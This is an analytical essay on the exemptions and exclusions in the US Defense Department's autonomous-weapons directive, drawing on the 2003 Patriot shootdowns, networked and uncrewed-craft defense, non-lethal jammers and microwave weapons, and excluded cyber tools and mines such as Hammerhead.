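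Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. According to Ding, it automatically classifies targets and chooses a weapon for each, and can operate with a high level of automation from tracking to firing. The crew can decide beforehand what the system may engage automatically, and can stop it from firing. Its missiles reach much farther than a gun, which gives the crew more time, but its radar also tracks friendly aircraft and airliners.

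In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley complains that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the computer's logic.

He traces this design to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Engineers adapted its control logic for Patriot, which operates lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews first used it in combat against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and according to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent.

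### The Tornado

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks. The first was a British Tornado, ZG710, which was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait early on 23 March 2003, local time. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly at the battery. The system sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

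The inquiry found many contributing causes:

- Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they drew on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them as it began its descent.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method, which all coalition aircraft were using.
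- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the airspace.
- The crew's training taught it to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognizing false alarms.

The board also criticized the rules of engagement and how aircraft routes were planned. It thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had been right. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the immediate cause was a misidentification by a battery following its self-defence rules. US investigators reached a similar conclusion. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that the investigators found no negligence and that nobody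 faced charges or discipline.

A few days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down Navy Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq, killing him as he flew back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. There are two accounts of how this happened.

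The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the conclusions of US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted its headquarters, which also labeled the track a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, then concluded that the track was heading toward it and the unit it was protecting. These reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile, and headquarters ordered the launch of two interceptors. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

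In Hawley's account, the loss of the Tornado made commanders want a second look before Patriot fired, so batteries kept their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at the track. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft.

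In Central Command's account, a person ordered the attack on the basis of bad information, while in Hawley's nobody decided to shoot. Hawley led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns, and his account explains how a false missile track could bring down an aircraft. He had also opposed the automatic mode for years, so the accident fitted his expectations. The two accounts may describe the same order, since an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire.

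The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, it said, there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Does supervision work in seconds?

The exemption relies on an operator who can step in. In the Tornado case, the British summary describes the crew as launching the missile, so they may have authorized the attack rather than failed to stop it. The crew could have prevented the attack, but they had little information with which to question the symbol on their display. If people with a minute to decide whether to fire could not recognize the error, someone watching an automatic weapon would be unlikely to do better.

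*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) blames decisions that the Army and its contractors made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. The Army's board found that crews had practiced rote drills instead of judgment, and that their training was too limited for such a lethal weapon. Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defense center, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

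The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It had engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused casualties or damage. In reviewing the shootdowns, the board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, that air defense units shared too little information, and that Patriot's operating protocol was poorly suited to the war. The protocol was largely automatic, and operators learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced only those nine missiles, among some 41,000 coalition flights.

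At this scale, errors are hard to avoid. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, there would have been roughly 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and even a failure rate of one in a million would produce two or three incidents. Patriot's record looks much worse when measured per engagement. US units made 11 engagements, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft.

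The board recommended more operator oversight and control. That may help when there are few targets, but it conflicts with the reason for the exemption. For example, after White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask for approval during a ballistic missile attack. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

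Putting a person in charge does not prevent such errors either. In July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Ding partly blames the display, which did not show how fast altitude was changing. An engineer on the project had asked for this feature in the 1970s, but his employer left it out. Operators had to compare altitude readings in their heads or on paper, in the roughly four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

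Patriot would probably have met the definition of supervision in 2003. Its operators could prevent launches and abort interceptors, and the definition covers what a weapon is designed to let operators do, not whether they are likely to do it in time. In Hawley's experience, the Pentagon similarly treated an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defenses as met if somebody was at the controls. Whether supervision is effective therefore depends mostly on the testing and training that exempt weapons still need. After 2003, the Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and taught crews to question its classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

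### Materiel targets with people inside

The Department of Defense's 2012 text let supervised weapons select and engage targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Human Rights Watch (2013) described the exemption as excluding human targets. The 2023 text instead uses the phrase "materiel targets". Scharre considers the new wording simpler but the same in substance, so that the weapons may still attack objects, including aircraft and vehicles, but not people.

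A piloted jet diving to bomb a ship is a good test of this view. The jet is materiel, and the Department of Defense's 2023 text makes no exception for crewed equipment. The 2012 wording is more ambiguous. It could forbid a weapon only from looking for humans to attack, in which case the weapon may shoot at the jet. It could also forbid attacking anything known to contain a human, since shooting down a piloted jet generally means attacking the pilot too.

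Scharre is probably right about what the Pentagon intended. The Army originally built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, most of them piloted. On the broader reading, the exemption would not have covered this use. But the new wording removes some of the textual support for that reading, so it is more favorable to the Pentagon than the old wording, even if officials never meant to change the policy.

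The same is true of vehicles and boats. If a swarm of armed speedboats attacks a destroyer, a supervised automatic gun exempt from the senior review could sink them all, killing everyone aboard the boats. A truck bomb speeding toward a base's gate would also be a permissible target, even with a driver inside. The hardest case is a motorcycle, because aiming at the machine is practically the same as aiming at its rider. On Scharre's reading, a weapon that recognizes motorcycles could still qualify for the exemption.

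The condition therefore protects only people on foot. A reasonable argument for this distinction is that radar can measure whether an object is flying fast toward a ship, whereas it would be much harder to determine with software whether a person on foot is attacking, fleeing or surrendering. But this argument holds only if the weapon has correctly identified the object.

In 2003, Patriot classified two crewed aircraft, White's jet and the Tornado, as missiles. If the Pentagon narrowed the exemption to uncrewed targets, the services could no longer use it for weapons meant to shoot down piloted jets. The change would not have prevented the deaths of White or the Tornado's crew, because the operators believed they were defending themselves against missiles, which are uncrewed.

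## Remote interceptors and armed escorts for drones: the exemptions added in 2023

In 2012, the exemption for supervised weapons applied only to protecting people on an occupied base or aboard a ship, vehicle or aircraft that carried its own defenses. The 2023 text extended it to two groups of weapons that would previously have needed the senior review. The first group is supervised weapons located away from the people they protect, an arrangement the directive calls "networked defense". The second, added in a new paragraph, 1.2.d.(3), is supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft.

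### Defending a ship from another ship

The networked clause keeps all the other conditions of the older exemption. Only the weapon's location has changed.

Armed uncrewed escorts can give a warship more time to stop a missile. A warship has about 93 seconds' warning of a subsonic missile that it detects at its radar horizon, 28 kilometers away. If an uncrewed vessel with a radar at the same height sails 28 kilometers ahead, toward the threat, it can detect the missile 56 kilometers from the warship, which doubles the warning to about 187 seconds. If the vessel also carries interceptors, it can shoot first and leave the warship time for a second attempt. Putting sailors on the forward vessel to keep its weapons exempt would place them closest to the enemy.

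Scharre points out that the old rule kept people close enough to the weapon to shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned, and the new rule doesn't. How much this matters depends on the weapon. A Patriot battery several kilometers from the air base it defends still has its own crew, who can cut the power. An unattended launcher on a barge has no crew, so its operator relies entirely on a data link.

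Even a person standing next to the weapon would rarely prevent the first bad shot. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003, for example, was with its battery. Being close helps more when a fault keeps a gun firing, because someone can stop it even if the computer doesn't respond to commands.

### If the operator loses contact

A remote weapon that loses its link can either stop firing or keep operating without human control. Stopping lets an enemy disable it by jamming the link before attacking, but if it keeps operating, nobody can correct its mistakes.

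The directive doesn't directly address this choice. But a supervised weapon must let its operator prevent "unacceptable" damage even when the weapon fails, and the Department of Defense counts degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure. A weapon that keeps fighting indefinitely without a link therefore shouldn't qualify as supervised and would need the senior review.

But the word "unacceptable" is open to interpretation. Designers could let a launcher finish intercepting the missiles it is already tracking before it shuts down, and argue that nothing it might hit in those 30 seconds would amount to unacceptable damage. That argument seems reasonable in the open ocean during a war, but much less so beside a civilian air route. The exemption leaves this judgment to the service that wants the weapon.

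Networks also make it harder to say what the weapon is. The radar, the software that identifies targets, the launcher and the operator may be in four different places, but the networked clause refers to a weapon system that is or isn't "co-located" with a base, as if it were one object. If the Pentagon treated the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, as CSIS proposes, it would at least have to test the parts together. This matters because a working launcher can still destroy an airliner if a distant radar gives it a false track.

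### The missing words

The exemption for protecting uncrewed craft is much shorter than the one for protecting people, and it omits several conditions.

| Condition | Protecting people, 1.2.d.(2) | Protecting uncrewed craft, 1.2.d.(3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervision | An operator can stop the attack | The same |
| Targets | Materiel | Materiel |
| Area | "Local defense" | No limit stated |
| Trigger | The weapon intercepts an attempted attack | The weapon is "defending" the craft |
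| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | No limit stated |
| What the weapon protects | Bases and platforms with people on them | Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels |
| Status of what it protects | No limit stated | "Operationally deployed" |

Scharre noticed that the phrase "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" was missing and called this interesting, but he did not explain it. The omission is probably deliberate, because the directive's flow chart has the same difference. One possible reason is that an uncrewed vessel may have a poor link to its operator, making even one slow attacker hard for a person to handle, though the exemption also covers vessels with excellent links.

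The 2023 exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels omits the older exemption's limit to time-critical and saturation attacks, so it can cover a weapon that selects its own targets when there is no urgency. The older exemption does not cover automatic fire at a surveillance drone that circles a base for an hour. If the drone circles an uncrewed supply ship instead, the weapon's developers need only argue that shooting it down defends the ship to qualify for the newer one.

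The absence of the word "local" from the exemption for uncrewed craft matters most for armed escorts. A reconnaissance drone might fly into enemy territory with a second drone that carries missiles and has a human supervisor. An air-defense battery 40 kilometers ahead could shoot down the reconnaissance drone. If the escort finds and destroys the battery before the battery's radar is on, it has protected its companion by attacking materiel. Militaries usually call this offensive mission the suppression of enemy air defenses. The exemption for protecting people would not cover it because the escort is not intercepting an attack, but the exemption for uncrewed craft doesn't clearly exclude it.

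The two exemptions can also produce an odd result. If a gun is mounted on an uncrewed boat beside a destroyer, all the conditions about local defense and the kind of attack apply when the gun protects the destroyer and its sailors, but not when it protects the boat itself.

### An armed vessel among hostile boats

Suppose the Navy sends an uncrewed patrol vessel into a strait where a hostile force keeps fast armed boats, some of them crewed. The vessel has an automatic gun with a range of two kilometers. An operator ashore watches through its cameras and can order the gun to stop. The American military may already be working on something similar. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

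A boat traveling at 40 knots covers two kilometers in 97 seconds and the last 500 meters in 24 seconds. If six boats turn toward the vessel and open fire, the gun is plainly defending the vessel when it shoots back. Its fire would probably meet even the stricter conditions for a crewed ship.

Now suppose one boat follows at 1.5 kilometers without firing. If it turned to attack, the operator would have 73 seconds to examine it, enough for a single target, so the gun doesn't need to select the boat automatically. There is also no attack yet. But the exemption for uncrewed craft doesn't require one, so the Navy could argue that a gun designed to fire at such a boat is defending the vessel from an expected attack.

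The argument is weaker if the boats are fleeing, and it fails if they are tied up at a pier. Sinking them there might well make the vessel safer later, but so would destroying the depot that fuels them. If "defending" the vessel included attacking every target that could someday threaten it, the word would not limit the exemption.

The most sensible way to distinguish defense from attack is by the boat's behavior toward the vessel. The gun is defending the vessel when it fires at boats that are attacking or about to attack, but it is attacking when it selects boats because of their type, their past actions or what they might do later. By this test, the boat that follows at a distance is a legitimate target only if something else, such as a missile launcher turning toward the vessel, shows that an attack is imminent.

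A commander could still get around the test by sending the vessel toward the boats until they attacked, so that its gun fired only at attackers. Each shot would be defensive even though the purpose of the mission was to sink the boats. The exemption depends on intended use, so a vessel that the Navy plans to use this way should need the senior review, but this safeguard works only if the Navy is honest about its plans.

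The directive does not define "defending", set a maximum distance, or specify when a defensive engagement ends. American rules of engagement offer some guidance, because they generally let forces fire in self-defense at an attacker or at somebody who has shown an intent to attack. But those rules constrain the people who use the gun and don't determine whether the three officials must approve it first. If a commander later wants to send the vessel to clear the harbor, the Department of Defense requires specific approval through the senior review, even if the gun hasn't changed.

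### Drones over American bases

The most pressing use for supervised weapons in the United States is shooting down small drones. In January 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) warned the Secretary and the military services about the protection of domestic sites. Some recent incursions reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed airborne for long periods.

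The older exemption already covered occupied bases. For these bases, the networked clause lets the Pentagon put interceptors outside the fence, or use one remote launcher to protect several sites, without the senior review.

Existing counter-drone weapons often don't need this exemption, because a person picks the target. The Army's LIDS combines radar, cameras and a small interceptor called Coyote. Its software tracks an approaching drone. A soldier normally decides whether to attack, and the Coyote then homes in on the drone. LOCUST, a 20-kilowatt laser, tracks a drone and keeps its beam on it once an operator has chosen to engage. Used this way, both are semi-autonomous, and the first exemption covers them if they have no autonomous mode.

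Outsiders can't easily check how the Pentagon has classified either weapon. A spokesperson refused to discuss how the review process applied to any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Swarms are the main reason to let such weapons do more on their own. If a radar detects small drones at three kilometers and they fly at 25 meters per second, they arrive in two minutes. An operator who needs ten seconds per drone can examine 12 of them in that time. A swarm of 50 would require five operators, ready at the same moment, at every base that might face one. One person supervising an automatic weapon could replace them, although that person could not examine each target either. The Pentagon is also buying weapons suited to swarms. *Catching up on the Pentagon's latest drone moves* (Brest, 2026) reported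 two agreements for directed-energy weapons.

Base commanders now have more freedom to act against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed guidance on 8 December 2025 that removed limits tying defensive action to a base's boundary. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, said unauthorized flights were a surveillance threat even before they crossed the perimeter. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on the guidance, says commanders have discretion to defend against "all manner" of drone threats.

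This freedom is wider than the exemption for protecting bases. The new guidance counts a drone that photographs a runway from outside the fence as a threat, but the Pentagon would still need the senior review to develop a weapon that shoots it down automatically, unless another exemption applied, such as the one for non-lethal force.

### The 2026 counter-drone memo

Hegseth later sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons with a five-page memo dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon released on 2 October. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported that officials must treat any delay in handling a request as an operational risk. If they have not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. An official who refuses a request must send the task force a written explanation.

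The memo targets four causes of delay, which *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists in its summary of the Pentagon's announcement:

- The Pentagon must set up a single process for authorizing systems to operate on its networks, so that tested systems get approval in days or weeks instead of months.
- Its chief information officer must recommend faster ways to approve the use of radio frequencies.
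- The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Lawyers should generally finish a legal review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

Officials may also grant interim or conditional approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. The memo doesn't change the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons.

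A "corrected copy" dated 5 November made smaller changes, mostly to the role of lawyers. As Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, it dropped references to a deputy general counsel who was to support the task force and related programs. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The corrected copy also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with the deputy's help. This was probably a legal review, not the senior review before fielding, since a lawyer was to help coordinate it.

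Neither the summary of the Pentagon's announcement nor Vincent's reports on the two versions mention Directive 3000.09 or the senior review, and the review is not one of the four delays on the list. The memo therefore appears to leave the exemptions unchanged. It is less clear whether the 30-day rule would apply if a counter-drone weapon needed approval from the three senior officials, because the summary refers to approval authorities in general.

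The memo still matters for exempt weapons, because Horowitz's case for exempting them rests on the ordinary reviews, which the memo speeds up. Some of the changes don't weaken those reviews, since two services gain little from testing the same interceptor twice for the same job. But suppose one service approves an automatic launcher for a desert base, and another wants to put it near a city airport. Because the equipment is identical, the second service might describe the use as identical too and skip the new safety review. Officials who must explain every delay and refusal to the task force have a strong incentive to accept that description.

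Coordination with civilian agencies is another weak point. Briefly's *Defending the Homeland* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hegseth had approved lending a LOCUST laser to US Customs and Border Protection for use at Fort Bliss, Texas. Those involved did not coordinate the test with the Federal Aviation Administration. The risk to aircraft there did not depend on whether a human or software selected the target, but an automatic weapon would make the same lapse more dangerous because its operator would have less time to recognize a light aircraft.

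In November 2026, five federal departments agreed on a process for evaluating counter-drone technologies before deployment (Singsit, 2026, *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*). The agreement aims to counter drones without endangering civilians (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). This process might catch some problems that a faster review inside the Pentagon would miss.

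### Protecting people and protecting equipment

The case for networked defense is fairly strong. A launcher in a better position gives the people under attack more time, and the exemption still applies only when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle target by target. Losing the manual shutdown is a real drawback, but designers can reduce it by adding backup links and making the weapon stop when it loses contact.

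There is also a good argument for exempting uncrewed craft. Without the exemption, a gun that needed no senior review on a crewed patrol boat would need two approvals on an uncrewed one doing the same job. That would discourage the Navy from taking sailors out of danger. Uncrewed craft also need some protection, because an enemy who knows they can't shoot back can take them. In August 2022, an Iranian ship took an unarmed American Saildrone in tow in the Persian Gulf and released it after a US patrol ship approached.

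That incident is also a good argument against automatic fire. Nobody on the American side was in danger, and people got the drone back without firing a shot. If a supervised gun had classified the tow as an attack and fired, it could have killed Iranian sailors and started a much larger fight over a drone. On Scharre's reading of "materiel", the Iranian ship would have been a permissible target even with a crew aboard.

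Time pressure is also a weaker reason to automate the defense of an empty vessel than of a destroyer. Hundreds of people may die if a destroyer's crew wait too long, while the Navy loses only a boat if an uncrewed vessel's operator does. That risk is often worth taking near a crowded coast, where a fast boat may belong to smugglers, fishermen or a foreign coast guard.

The Pentagon could keep most of the benefit by adding the missing words about local defense and time-critical or saturation attacks to paragraph 1.2.d.(3). A gun designed to stop six boats rushing an uncrewed vessel would still be exempt, but one designed to fire at a boat only following the vessel, or at a ship slowly towing it away, would need approval from the three officials.

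## Jammers, cyber tools and mines: non-lethal force and weapons outside the directive

Paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel. Unlike the exemptions for Phalanx or for armed escorts, it doesn't require that an operator be able to stop the attack or that the weapon be defending anything. A jammer could fly into enemy territory with no data link and interfere with whatever radars it found, and its developers would not need approval from the three senior officials.

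A weapon must meet all the limits on force and target. A drone that shoots at empty trucks doesn't qualify because bullets are kinetic, meaning they do their damage by striking something. An acoustic device that drives people away from a fence with painful noise doesn't qualify because it targets people. An interceptor that throws a net over a drone is a closer case. It attacks equipment and may not break it, but the net is a physical object that hits its target, so the force is probably kinetic, though the directive doesn't define the word.

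The flow chart is slightly stricter than the paragraph because it covers weapons that "only" apply this kind of force, so a drone that chose targets for both a jammer and a missile would not qualify.

### What the Pentagon means by "non-lethal"

The exemption applies to force used "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E. *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (Department of Defense, 2013), as the directive is titled, defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or materiel immediately, while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and undesired damage to property. Their intended effects are reversible. Reversibility is usually measured by the time and effort needed to return the target to its earlier function.

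A weapon can therefore kill someone and still count as non-lethal, because the definition depends on design and main use, and the policy accepts some risk of death. A bomb does not count as non-lethal even if it destroys an empty truck and kills nobody, because non-lethal weapons must work by means other than "gross physical destruction".

Non-lethal weapons have some checks of their own. Developers must study the full range of a weapon's effects on people before troops use it, and the services must arrange a legal review and, where appropriate, a review of compliance with arms control agreements.

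### An autonomous radar jammer

An uncrewed aircraft might fly ahead of American bombers to jam enemy radars. Its software compares the signals it receives with a library of enemy radars, selects the radar that most threatens the bombers, and transmits noise on that radar's frequency. No operator has chosen the radar, so the aircraft is an autonomous weapon. But the target is equipment, and nothing strikes the radar, which works again once the jamming stops.

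Israel's Harpy drone searches for the same targets in much the same way, but it would need both senior approvals because it blows them up. The jammer still must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend. If it has no link to an operator, it will need something like a timer or a geographic boundary to make it stop.

On a strict reading, a jammer would need the senior review, even though it looks like the clearest case for this exemption. The exemption requires force to be applied "in accordance with" Directive 3000.03E, which does not apply to jamming, radio-frequency countermeasures or several other kinds of electronic warfare. *DoD Policy on Non-Lethal Weapons, and Other New Directives*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, also notes this limit.

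The more natural reading is that a weapon must follow Directive 3000.03E as far as that policy applies to it. The Department of Defense's 2012 text supports this, because it gave "some forms of electronic attack" as its example of exempt force. The word "some" matters because American doctrine also counts radar-homing missiles as electronic attack. When officials updated the references in 2017, they left this example beside a citation of Directive 3000.03E, which had excluded jamming for four years, so they evidently either saw no conflict or didn't notice one.

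The 2023 text gives no example. This omission probably didn't change the policy, since the flow chart still exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic force without mentioning Directive 3000.03E. But the omission removed the best evidence that the drafters had jammers in mind, and restoring the example would settle the question.

A jammer can do harm without damaging anything, for instance by interfering with an airliner's navigation, so permission to transmit is an important check on its use. Hegseth's counter-drone memo may weaken that check. Under the corrected copy, according to Vincent, officials must record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction". An official may have a good reason to delay a jammer, such as a nearby airport, but that label describes only the danger of waiting.

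### A microwave weapon that drops drones

A high-power microwave weapon sends out a burst of radio energy that induces currents in a drone's circuits. A weak burst may only make the drone's computer restart and a strong one can burn out components, but either can bring the drone down.

The beam also spreads with distance. A beam 10 degrees wide covers a circle about 175 meters across at one kilometer and 525 meters across at three kilometers, where the energy is a ninth as intense. One burst can therefore hit many drones in a swarm, but software that selects one drone may also be selecting everything near it, including a friendly drone.

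The weapon is non-kinetic in the military's usual sense, since only energy reaches the target. It is less clear whether it is non-lethal under Directive 3000.03E. The policy's list of excluded electronic warfare doesn't include microwave weapons by name, although someone could try to describe one as a radio-frequency countermeasure. If the policy applies, the weapon's effects should be reversible. They meet that standard if the drone restarts and lands, but not if it burns out and crashes.

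The Pentagon could argue that the microwaves only disable the circuits and that the fall wrecks the drone, but this is a weak argument when the weapon's purpose is to make drones fall. The policy's concern with "undesired" damage doesn't help the Pentagon much either, because even if the operator wants to wreck an enemy drone, the intended effect on the target is still supposed to be reversible.

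A service could often avoid this argument by using the separate exemption for defending bases. An operator-supervised weapon that defends an occupied base against a swarm qualifies for that exemption, even if it destroys every drone. The dispute matters more for a weapon that runs without supervision, or one that automatically attacks a single surveillance drone circling a base, because the base-defense exemption covers neither.

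### People inside the target, or under it

A weapon that disables a machine can kill people without touching them. A drone that loses power at a height of 100 meters falls for about 4.5 seconds if air resistance is negligible. If it was flying forward at 25 meters per second, it would land more than 110 meters from where it lost power. A weapon on a base's perimeter could therefore drop a drone on a road outside the fence, or on the barracks the weapon was protecting.

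This risk doesn't disqualify the weapon from the exemption, because its target is the drone and non-lethal weapons may carry some risk of death. But designers of exempt weapons must still make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, and the Department of Defense counts unacceptable collateral damage as part of these. Designers could, for example, stop the weapon from firing when the expected crash site is crowded.

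Crewed targets are harder to judge. A car or helicopter still counts as materiel when people are inside, at least on Scharre's reading. A microwave weapon that stops a car's engine at a checkpoint will usually leave the driver alive, and Directive 3000.03E lists stopping vehicles and vessels among the purposes of non-lethal weapons. The same burst aimed at a helicopter in flight could kill everyone aboard. Nobody could reasonably say that a weapon intended for that purpose minimizes fatalities, so it should need the senior review unless another exemption applies. The sensible test is what usually happens to the people inside the target when the weapon works as intended.

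However, a non-lethal weapon doesn't lose its exemption by helping another weapon kill. Directive 3000.03E allows commanders to use non-lethal weapons alongside lethal ones, and lists making lethal weapons more effective as one of the benefits. The imaginary jammer is meant to let bombers through, and their bombs may kill the radar's crew, but the jammer remains exempt because it applies no lethal force itself.

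### Weapons outside the directive altogether

Most of the directive's requirements, such as those on testing and human judgment, still apply to a weapon that is exempt from the senior review, but none apply to a weapon excluded from the directive. Nobody has to document why an excluded weapon was not reviewed. Other rules still apply to it, including those on acquisition and the law of war.

The 2023 text excludes seven categories:

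| Category | Example | What would bring a similar system inside the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber capabilities | Malware that finds and attacks computers | Using a physical weapon or jamming instead |
| Unarmed platforms | A reconnaissance drone | Arming it |
| Unguided munitions | An ordinary artillery shell | A seeker that homes in on a target |
| Manually guided munitions | A missile that follows a laser held on the target by an operator | A seeker that homes in without the operator's help |
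| Mines | CAPTOR, a mine that fires a torpedo | No boundary stated |
| Unexploded ordnance | A bomb that failed to go off | No boundary stated |
| Systems that are not weapons | A driverless supply truck | Arming it |

The 2012 list did not include the last category, which looks redundant in a policy on weapons. Its exclusion for unarmed platforms applied only to uncrewed ones, while the 2023 exclusion also covers crewed ones.

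Most of these exclusions don't leave out any autonomous weapons. An artillery shell can't choose a target, and an operator chooses the target for a laser-guided missile. A reconnaissance drone may find targets by itself, but something else has to attack them. If the drone passed targets directly to a missile launcher, the Pentagon might have to decide whether the two formed one weapon, the same problem that targeting software raises. The directive also doesn't define "unarmed". But it covers non-kinetic force, so a drone with a jammer is best understood as armed. Otherwise, the exemption for non-lethal force would be nearly useless.

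The exclusions for cyber capabilities and mines are different, because both categories contain weapons that select their own targets.

### Cyber tools

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. It spread from machine to machine and sabotaged only those connected to a particular configuration of industrial equipment. The Pentagon would call a physical weapon autonomous if it found and wrecked centrifuges this way.

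In 2022, CSIS suggested that such tools were left out because dozens of militaries already used autonomous cyber weapons and missile defenses, and this was broadly accepted. That can't be the full explanation, because missile defenses are just as familiar, yet the directive exempts them only from the senior review and keeps its other requirements. Another reason may be that some of those requirements, such as limits on the area of an attack, are hard to apply to code that copies itself across networks.

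Unlike the exemption for non-lethal force, the cyber exclusion has no condition about harm. Malware that shut off a hospital's electricity would not need the senior review, but a jammer that might kill people could need it.

An exempt system can differ only slightly from one outside the directive. A counter-drone system might jam a drone's control signal with noise, or it might send false commands that make the drone land. A system that jams the signal is exempt from senior review but must still meet the directive's standards for testing and human judgment. If the Pentagon classified the false commands as a cyber capability, the directive wouldn't apply to them at all, even if both methods used the same antenna against the same drone.

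### A mine that fires a torpedo

CAPTOR was a Cold War mine with a torpedo inside. The page *mk 60 captor mine*, from a naval patrol squadron's VP4 Association, describes how it worked. A ship, submarine or aircraft laid the mine in deep water, where it lay dormant and listened. It ignored surface ships and friendly submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it launched the torpedo to attack it.

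The Navy has retired CAPTOR and is replacing it with Hammerhead, which uses a modified Mark 54 torpedo, according to Janes' *General Dynamics Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine*. The new mine has modern sensors and more autonomy, and the Navy has ordered $21.5 million of components (Military Aerospace's *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare*). Marine Technology Magazine (2024) reports that the torpedo has a range of at least six miles and that Hammerhead, unlike CAPTOR, can be controlled remotely.

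Hammerhead closely fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because, once active, it classifies a submarine as hostile and attacks without further input from an operator. No exemption would cover it in that mode, because it uses lethal force and waits for submarines instead of defending a base or ship. The Navy would need both senior approvals if it put the same sensors, software and torpedo on an uncrewed submarine in the same spot, but it needs neither for Hammerhead because Hammerhead is a mine.

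The Navy has the better reading, because the directive explicitly excludes mines and makes no exception for mines that release a guided munition. The text also gives some support to the opposite reading, since the directive applies to "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection" and the Mark 54 is a homing torpedo.

Excluding ordinary mines makes sense. A pressure plate arguably "selects" whatever sets it off, but three top officials would add little by reviewing every such device, and these mines can hurt only people close to them. Hammerhead's torpedo could in principle reach a submarine anywhere within about 113 square miles, and whether it attacks the right one depends on software. That makes Hammerhead more like a loitering munition that waits underwater. Limiting the exclusion to mines that explode where they lie would bring Hammerhead under the directive without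 affecting older mines.

### Other rules on mines and cyber operations

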